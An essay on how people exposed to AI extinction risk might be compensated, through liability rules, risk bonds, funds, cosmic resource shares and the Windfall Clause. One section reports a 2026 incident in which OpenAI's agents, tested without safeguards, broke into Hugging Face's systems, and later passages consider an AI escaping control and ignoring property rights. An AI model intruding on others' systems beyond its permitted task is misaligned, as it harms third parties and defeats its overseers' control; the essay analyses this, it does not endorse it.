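In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other AI companies would have to cover the rest. If the damage were $3 trillion and the company responsible could pay only $1 trillion, the others would owe $2 trillion, divided according to how risky each of them is. Unlike joint and several liability, this rule would charge even companies that had nothing to do with the catastrophe.

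Friedman hopes this would lead rivals to monitor one another and share safety techniques instead of racing. He would normally make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay, so that it couldn't take risks with their money. But the rule applies only after a court finds a company liable, and he admits it would have little effect if courts rarely did. His suggested measures of risk, such as computing power and revenue, are also poor indicators of how careful a company is.

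AI risk bonds would instead raise the money for compensation from investors. They adapt the catastrophe bonds that insurers have used since the 1990s for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI company would define in advance what counts as a disaster, sell bonds and put the investors' money in a protected account. If the disaster happened, the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, the investors would get it back with interest. If a safe investment pays 4% a year, a bond with a 2% chance of losing everything would have to pay about 6.1% to give the same average return. If the company cut that chance to 1%, it could offer about 5.1%, saving roughly $100 million a year on $10 billion of bonds.

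Victims could collect quickly, without having to prove fault, but only up to the amount in the account. The company also writes the definition of a disaster, so a careless definition could exclude the accidents that matter most. The interest rate would not reflect the risk of extinction, because an investor who expected to die with everyone else would lose her safe investments too and so would have no financial reason to demand more interest on the bond. The proposal's designers deliberately left extinction aside and focused on failures of present AI systems.

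In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) models his proposal on Vermont's climate law. Vermont decided that companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about two decades should pay part of what climate change costs the state. It planned to spend the money on repairs and on preparing for future floods. An AI version would bill developers, and large companies that adopt AI, for public costs such as recovery from cyberattacks or help for people who lose their jobs.

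The state would impose the charge after the damage and keep the money. The hardest part would be dividing the charge among companies, because AI risk has no standard unit like a tonne of carbon. Frazier suggested looking at which companies released the most advanced and popular models, but this has the same weakness as market-share liability. He also warned that charging companies for conduct that was legal at the time might be unconstitutional. Industry groups and the US Justice Department have since sued over Vermont's law. A state could at least give companies notice by passing an AI law before any catastrophe.

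### Liability law in late 2026

No law in the United States or the European Union makes AI developers pay people for exposing them to extinction risk. The main US federal law specific to AI covers intimate images published without consent, Axios reported in August 2026, so most people harmed by AI have to sue under older laws. OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and similar harms. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if the courts see the technology as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that a company tested, released or monitored its system carelessly, and experts still disagree about what careful practice is.

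Product liability offers some claimants an easier route. Most US states hold manufacturers strictly liable for certain defective products, and courts have sometimes added punitive damages. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that much depends on whether a court treats a chatbot as a product or as a service that produces speech. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

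The EU's new product liability directive, which will apply from December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier for people to prove that a defect caused their injury. But it compensates individuals for damage such as death, injury or lost data, so people who were only endangered would have nothing to claim for. A model that escaped during internal testing would probably fall outside the directive, because it covers products that a company has put on the market.

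### The break-in at Hugging Face

One case shows how far this law is from Weil's proposal. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an unreleased one, without the usual safeguards. About 700 of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, call the incident a "warning shot", which is also Weil's term for a near miss.

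To apply Weil's method, a court would first decide whether testing such models is abnormally dangerous or whether OpenAI was careless. If it found either, it would add up the losses, including repairs and forensic work. It would then estimate the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe that a reasonable person would have seen when the test began, and ask whether precautions against this break-in would also have reduced that risk. They probably would have, because barriers that kept these agents inside the test might also have contained a more dangerous system.

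The size of the risk would be much harder to agree on. Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million and nobody else lost anything. The punitive damages would be $82 million if the test carried a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, and $82 billion if the chance was one in a million. Expert witnesses could easily differ by that factor of a thousand. Hugging Face would receive all of the punitive damages except any part the court sent to a safety fund.

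Under existing law the award would be far smaller. At nine times the loss it would be $45 million, and Hugging Face would have to prove malice or recklessness to get even that. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that nobody told the models to attack the company and that malice did not motivate them. But a court would look at the state of mind of the people at OpenAI, which is in dispute. A lawsuit claims that they knew their agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If so, that would be good evidence of recklessness.

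The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), not Hugging Face, filed that lawsuit in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and of competing unfairly by leaving others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. The second accusation is close to Bostrom and colleagues' complaint about risk externalities. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change how it develops AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

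Hugging Face has a more obvious claim, since California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer system sue for its losses. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish a record of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences. Even if the full $100 million counted as payment for extinction risk, it would cover only about a one-in-820-million chance of extinction.

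Other people might have claims too. The agents downloaded private code and data, but it is unsettled whether a developer is liable under intellectual property law for what its agents take (Ritti, 2026, *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*). Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve documents. If they sue and win, penalties would normally go to their states. The girl in Azerbaijan has no claim, because the break-in did not harm her. But she might gain more from the order LASST wants than from any award to Hugging Face, because safer testing would protect her too.

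### Paying the wrong people

Most of these schemes are designed to charge for imposing the risk rather than to compensate the eight billion people exposed to it, so little of the money would reach them.

| Scheme | Who pays, and when | Who sets the price | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | The developer, after a smaller accident | Juries, with expert advice | The injured claimants and perhaps a safety fund |
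| Nuclear-style insurance | The developer, through premiums | Insurers | Victims of a disaster, up to a limit |
| Government insurance | The developer, before each training run | Surveys of experts | Mainly safety researchers |
| Shared residual liability | The other AI companies, after a disaster | Courts and a formula for risk | Victims of the disaster |
| AI risk bonds | The developer, through interest, and investors if disaster strikes | Investors and auditors | Victims of the disaster, up to the value of the bonds |
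| AI superfund | AI companies, after public losses | State officials | The state |

None of these schemes deals well with governments that impose the risk themselves. As Weil points out, states are usually immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

A government could change the last column without weakening the deterrent. For example, it could collect Trout's fee and divide it equally among everyone alive, though this would leave less for safety research. But most of the money would have to go to foreigners, who can't vote in its elections, and many of them live in countries without the institutions to handle their claims. Tran suggests international funds, like those for people injured by vaccines, as one way to reach places where private insurance is weak. She also asks why the public should underwrite the risks of private AI companies,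 whose products are not clearly a public good like vaccination.

Even a perfect fund would struggle to compensate people adequately, because it would have to pay everyone alive. The $83 billion from the drug trial comes to about $10 per person, and delivering $10 to someone in a remote village might cost more than $10. A company that gave away its entire value of $1 trillion could pay everyone about $122, enough to compensate each person for a one-in-82,000 chance of death. For a 1% risk, the company would owe about 820 times as much.

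## Paying from cosmic resources held in common

Even if every AI company and its backers paid all they had to compensate people for a 1% extinction risk, most of the debt would remain unpaid as an orphan share. Either the people exposed to the risk would go without that money or someone else would have to provide it. Space resources look like a painless source because they are enormous and nobody is using them yet.

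### Funds that pay without assigning blame

Countries often cover orphan shares from a common fund. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Insurers finance it and pass on the cost, so careful drivers help pay for crashes they didn't cause. Since 1974, people injured in accidents in New Zealand have received treatment and part of their lost wages without having to prove fault, but they gave up the right to sue for compensation in exchange. Levies on employers, workers and motorists provide much of the money. In the United States, buyers of childhood vaccines pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. The money compensates the few people whom a vaccine seriously injures, even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

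These schemes suggest a good answer to the complaint that future people imposed no risk. The girl in Azerbaijan didn't impose one either, and once the debtor has run out of money, someone innocent must bear the loss. It seems better to spread it across a vast, rich civilisation than to leave it with her, since each later person might lose too little to notice.

But the people who finance these funds currently take part in the activity that causes the harm. Motorists pay for crashes, and families who use vaccines pay for vaccine injuries. Since 1999 New Zealand has tried to set its levies high enough to cover the lifetime cost of each year's injuries, so that later workers and drivers don't inherit the bill. The closest equivalent for AI would be a levy on chips, training runs or subscriptions, which living people would pay. The Motor Insurers' Bureau can also reclaim its money from the uninsured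 driver. A cosmic fund that compensated everyone without seeking repayment would let AI developers avoid liability.

### Who owns the stars

Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and calls such activity "the province of all mankind". Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means, but the treaty doesn't name an owner.

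In *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, O'Brien uses the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom to interpret Article II. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is difficult to keep people out of, and each person's use leaves less for others. O'Brien argues that excluding others from a place in space amounts to appropriating it, so the treaty forbids exclusion. If so, nobody could pay the girl with a star of her own, because owning it would mean being able to keep other people away.

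That interpretation is losing support. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that until recently the treaty seemed to rule out private claims as well, because private property needs a state to guarantee it. But a 2015 US law lets American companies own what they extract in space, and Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) describes a long American campaign to deregulate space. The 1979 Moon Agreement calls for sharing the benefits, but O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE* quotes its aim as "equitable sharing by all States Parties", which means governments rather than individuals. Fewer than 20 countries have joined it, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

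A fund could instead keep the stars and pay out rent. Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024) quotes a proposal by Lowe to rent out plots for limited periods. Users would keep their profits and get some of the rent back if, for example, they helped to reduce poverty. *Georgism in Space* (Harsimony, 2022) proposes taxing the value of cosmic land and paying everyone a dividend. It warns that a high tax could slow settlement, and some of the universe will move permanently out of reach if people expand too slowly. If the rent is shared among everyone alive each year, the girl gets no more than somebody born after the danger has passed. If it goes only to exposed people and their heirs, settlers born long after the danger will have to pay rent to those heirs.

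Left-libertarians have thought most about how to divide things that nobody made. They hold that each person owns herself but that everyone has some egalitarian claim to natural resources. Hillel Steiner proposed that people who take natural resources pay their value into a global fund, from which everyone draws an equal share. He also argued that future people have no rights against people alive now, so his theory would let the living divide up the galaxies among themselves. Michael Otsuka gave later generations more protection. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), he argued that when each generation dies, it must let resources at least as valuable as those it acquired become unowned again.

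### Paying people with their own property

If exposed people already own a fraction *f* of a common fund, a payment of *X* to them from the fund includes *fX* of their own property. Their net gain is (1 − *f*)*X*, and everyone else loses the same amount.

If the fund belongs only to people now alive, *f* is 1 and they gain nothing, like equal shareholders who compensate themselves. If it belongs equally to the 10^35 people who might ever live, *f* is about 8 × 10^−26, and almost all the compensation comes from later people. If exposed people own half, half the stars they receive were already theirs and the other half come from later people. So whatever *f* is, the fund can compensate exposed people as a group only by taking from people who imposed no risk on them.

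If nobody owns space, paying with it takes away no one's property. Robert Nozick, following John Locke, thought that people may take unowned things if this leaves nobody else worse off, a weaker form of Locke's condition that they leave "enough and as good" for others. Giving everyone alive a star each would use less than a hundred-millionth of even the lowest estimate of reachable stars, so it would easily meet Nozick's condition. But a driver who owes a pedestrian $500 does not settle the debt by telling her about a blackberry patch where anyone may pick, and AI developers who paid with unowned stars would likewise be giving up nothing of their own.

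A defender of the fund could reply that later people have no complaint, because they would not exist if history had gone differently. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A woman born in 2300 can't say a smaller inheritance made her worse off if a more generous policy would have led to other people being born instead of her. That may be true, but the same reasoning would excuse leaving her almost nothing, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much to take.

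Many later people may be digital minds, which would run on computers instead of brains. Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives. Such minds would need energy to exist. Taking a star from them could therefore shorten their lives or reduce their number, while the same star might only slightly improve its new owner's life.

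### Charging the imposers' shares first

The case for a common fund assumes that the people who imposed the risk can't pay. They can't pay in dollars today, but they could if the stars were divided equally among everyone. With 10^18 to 10^20 stars and 8.2 billion people, each person would get between about 120 million and 12 billion stars.

Suppose a court finds 10,000 founders, investors, senior researchers and officials liable, and they forfeit their shares of the cosmic resources. Everyone alive would receive about 150 extra stars at the lower estimate and about 15,000 at the higher. Even if only 100 people were liable, everyone would receive about one and a half extra stars at the lower estimate. Everyone else would keep their equal share, and later generations would receive no less than they otherwise would have. A court could leave each liable person a thousand stars without noticeably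 reducing the compensation.

The fairest way to compensate people with cosmic resources is for those liable to forfeit their own shares when humanity divides up space. This requires a rule, made before the division, that the debt comes out of those shares first. Otherwise the debtors could give them to their children or put them in a trust. It also requires someone to decide who was liable and for how much. If humanity never divides up space, the debtors will have no shares to forfeit.

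### The tickets in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains an unusually concrete plan for dividing up space. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published it in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In their scenario, the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips, hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for several years, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared parts of the scenario to a fairy tale, because world leaders in it put aside politics and greed.

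The plan for space is in the epilogue and a supplement. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that the team worried about how policymakers would react to auctions of galaxies. Everyone would get a ticket worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, as a reader puts it in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, that is 100 million to 10 billion stars. People could sell their tickets, perhaps after a waiting period, and rules against slavery and torture would apply everywhere. The supplement also includes an option to release a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium.

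The plan doesn't seem to offer these shares as compensation for risk. The worry behind it is that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets the universe, they will spend the most dangerous years competing for position. Promising everyone a share would reduce that temptation, but this reason concerns people's future behavior and doesn't depend on what anyone suffered. The head of an AI company and the girl in Azerbaijan would also get equal tickets. Alexander describes bringing other countries into the agreement, in exchange for benefits such as part of the wealth from AI, as "a nice gesture" that "isn't strictly necessary", which isn't how people usually describe paying a debt.

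One idea in the epilogue does depend on past conduct: a tenth of the resources would be reserved for people who had behaved altruistically. Reducing the shares of people who had endangered everyone would apply the same principle in reverse.

In this scenario, many people would receive large sums long before they received a star. Alexander puts the citizen's dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The 2035 payment would more than cover the $1 million owed for a 10% extinction risk at American values. But ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese press report, describes the dividend as a payment by the US government to its own citizens, so the girl would depend on whatever her government obtained.

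### Selling a galaxy too cheaply

If people can sell their tickets, someone who is rich before AI arrives could end up owning a large part of the universe. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. A government could prevent this by banning ticket sales, as most countries ban the sale of votes and kidneys.

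Tradable tickets are hard to fault as compensation, though. If a driver pays a pedestrian the $500 he owes her, he has settled his debt even if she then loses the money at cards. The concentration of ticket ownership is a problem of distributive justice, and it mostly hurts people born later, who had no ticket to sell.

It is also unclear how many people would sell. The reader in the Alignment Forum discussion doubts there is enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the tickets. If buyers offered all the world's assets, worth roughly $500 trillion, for everyone's tickets, each ticket would sell for about $61,000. A person is owed $100,000 for a 1% risk if lives are valued as they are in the United States, so selling a ticket today could not fully cover even that amount. The price would rise if AI made the buyers much richer.

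A ticket also gives its owner power over other people. If 10^35 people could live around 10^18 to 10^20 stars over the remaining lifespan of the universe, each star could support 10^15 to 10^17 of them. A creditor's beliefs normally have no bearing on whether we should pay her, but they may matter when payment puts her in charge of a quadrillion people. The same reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to fanatics of any kind. Another participant replied that tolerating other people's religions has worked better than fighting over them, and that settlers would be unlikely to keep the same beliefs for thousands of years. A third worried that believers could order their AI systems to keep them faithful forever.

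### Whether anyone would honour the claim

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights would be unlikely to survive superintelligence, because they depend on someone with the power to enforce them. The Aztecs, for example, lost their gold to the better-armed Spanish. An AI system that had escaped human control would have no reason to respect ownership records in a government database, and one that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

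Alexander replied that developers might align AI in a more ordinary way, by making it follow the law and their published instructions, as a good employee would. Today's institutions could then change gradually, and money could keep its value. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends keeping liberal institutions, including property rights. It points out that Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but wages rose and political power spread. That history is encouraging, although the factory owners of Marx's time needed workers, and owners of advanced AI might not.

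Distance adds another difficulty, because the girl's heirs could hardly rely on a court in a distant galaxy. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, asks why anyone would respect private property on the scale of galaxies indefinitely when we can't count on that even on Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years.

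These doubts weaken the case for paying in distant galaxies much more than the case for sharing wealth near home, because a dividend needs a working government for only a few years, while a claim to a galaxy needs one for longer than any government has ever lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* also considers superintelligences that rule like benevolent gods and even out human inequalities. The girl might then do very well whether or not she had a ticket.

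### What a star is worth to a survivor

Only survivors can collect stars. To make up for an extinction risk *p* and a loss from death *L*, a payment *X* must therefore have a value to each survivor of

*u*(*X*) = *pL* / (1 − *p*).

The payment must be worth 0.053*L* at a 5% risk and a third of *L* at a 25% risk. *AI 2040* puts the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian press report. At those risks, the payment must be worth between 0.11*L* and 0.43*L*.

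These values measure how much better the payment makes someone's life, and there may be a limit to that. Suppose no payment is worth more than *M* times *L*. Then no number of galaxies is enough once *p* exceeds *M* / (1 + *M*). If the best possible payment would be worth as much to her as the rest of her life, *M* is 1 and the highest risk it can compensate for is 50%. If it could make her life only a fifth better, *M* is 0.2 and the highest risk is about 17%, which is within the range *AI 2040* gives.

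*M* depends on what survivors would have anyway. If the girl's stars paid for medicine that gave her a thousand extra years of healthy life, *M* could be far above 1. But if everyone gets that medicine free, the stars only add luxuries to a life that is already long and comfortable. The companies could reasonably count the medicine as part of the compensation if they provided it and it reaches her, but they can't then also claim that the stars are worth as much to her as they would be to someone without it.

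When *p* is below the limit, the payment could be very small by cosmic standards. *Splitting the Sun Equally* argues that a ten-billionth of the Sun's energy would give one person a life of absurd luxury. That is roughly 2,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses now. Suppose, for illustration, that this amount, *h*, gives a person half of the greatest benefit that resources could ever give her, and that

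*u*(*X*) = *ML* × *X* / (*X* + *h*).

The first units of energy then help a great deal and later ones help less and less. Setting this equal to the value she is owed gives *X* = *hp* / (*M*(1 − *p*) − *p*). With *M* at 1, the results are:

| Extinction risk | Value owed to each survivor | Energy owed to each survivor | Total for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010*L* | 0.010*h* | 0.8% of the Sun's output |
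| 5% | 0.053*L* | 0.056*h* | 4.6% of the Sun's output |
| 25% | 0.33*L* | 0.5*h* | 41% of the Sun's output |
| 40% | 0.67*L* | 2*h* | 1.6 Suns |
| 49% | 0.96*L* | 24.5*h* | 20 Suns |
| 50% or more | *L* or more | No amount is enough | – |

An equal share of the universe would be at least a hundred million stars per person, and for most of these risks a single star would be enough to compensate everybody. Even if *h* were a million times larger, the debt at a 25% risk would be about 410,000 stars, a negligible fraction of 10^18. Paying from common resources would therefore take very little from future people, which greatly weakens their objection. But the imposers could also easily pay from their own shares, so there would be no reason to charge anyone else.

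Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes the point about diminishing returns as a joke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so in a future run by oligarchs, the worst anyone could end up with is a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. Most people would probably be very happy with a moon. The moon would come from the share of someone who helped impose the risk, but he would be giving it as charity and could choose who received it.

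A comment on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* distinguishes the wish for material comfort, which a small amount of resources satisfies, from goals that always benefit from more. Someone who wants to live as long as physically possible might value the thousandth star almost as much as the first. Someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible is harder to compensate, because for her extinction would destroy far more than her own life, and giving her a larger share mostly moves stars from one owner to another.

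### People who die before the payment

About 60 million people die each year. If the danger lasts until 2040 and payment starts then, more than 800 million of the people alive now will have lived with the risk for years and died before being paid. Delaying AI may still be right, because it could make AI much safer, but it makes a share of the universe worse compensation for anyone who is old or ill.

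To include this in the formula, let *a* be the chance that, if humanity survives, a person is still alive when payment arrives and somebody honours her claim. The payment then has to be worth *pL* / ((1 − *p*)*a*). For a man of 80 who has a one in five chance of collecting, a 5% risk requires a payment worth 0.26*L* instead of 0.053*L*. If *a* is one in ten, even a payment worth as much as the rest of a person's life can't compensate for a risk above about 9%.

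Stars also take a long time to reach. The nearest one beyond the Sun is about four light years away, and the nearest large galaxy is about two and a half million. Bostrom and colleagues say that progress should preferably come soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of it, and they think superintelligence might soon make lifespans almost unlimited. Without a much longer life, the girl could benefit from a distant star only by selling it. A ban on sales would protect people from giving up a galaxy for too little, but it would also make the payment worthless to those with the least time left.

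The claim could pass to heirs. A man who cares about his grandchildren might value that almost as much as being paid himself, but someone without heirs would get nothing from it. Paying people while they are alive avoids this problem.

### Cash, shares and the Windfall Clause

Cash paid now has to be worth only *pL*, because people receive it whether or not humanity survives. It also reaches old people and doesn't depend on property rights surviving superintelligence. But companies can't afford to pay enough of it.

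Equity offers more if AI succeeds. Mentat's *The robot tax, rebranded* reports that OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI and pay out the returns. A government would have to set it up, and the girl's country has no major AI company. Shares in one company would also be poor compensation for a risk that several companies impose. If Google won the race and made OpenAI's shares worthless, a person who held only those shares would get nothing, so a fund would need a stake in every serious developer.

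A company could instead promise part of its future profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding commitment by AI companies to donate part of any profits that are extremely large compared with the world economy. In one illustration, a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. If a company's profits reached 20% of today's world output, it would give away about $7.8 trillion a year, or roughly $950 for each person alive.

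At that rate, paying $100,000 each would take about 105 years. If world output were 100 times larger, the company would pay the same amount in about a year. The clause charges the owners of AI companies before anyone else, so it is the most practical way to make those who impose the risk pay from their own shares. But it wasn't designed as compensation, and a company can refuse to sign it. To serve as compensation, it would also have to direct the money to the people exposed to the risk instead of to good causes in general.

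### A say over the risk

All the proposals so far would pay people for a danger that somebody else controls. The people exposed to it could instead get some control over it. At $10 million per life, cutting the extinction risk from 5% to 4% is worth about $100,000 to each person, as much as a century of the windfall payments in that example. Unlike a star, this reduction in risk is worth most in the case where everyone would otherwise have died, which compensation can't cover.

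Control is difficult to share among eight billion people. If each person had a veto, any one of them could stop AI forever. If each had one vote, the girl's vote would hardly ever change the result. She would benefit mainly from what people in her position could do together, for example through an international body that had to approve dangerous training runs. *AI 2040* gives most countries much less control than that. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" of an agreement between the United States and China.

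Giving people a say in the decision does not compensate them for the risk that remains. If the world voted to accept a 4% risk, anyone outvoted or too young to vote would still have a claim to compensation. But a company that had given people a real chance to refuse could argue much more convincingly that those who voted in favour were obliged to let it proceed without compensating them.

Future people can't vote today, but present institutions can leave some decisions to them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Under that approach, governments could pay people exposed to the risk from the developers' profits or from resources near Earth, and leave distant galaxies undivided. This would work only if nobody seized unowned resources in the meantime. The forum version of *How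 to Make the Future Better* lists the ability to grab unowned resources within the solar system as one reason space governance could matter.
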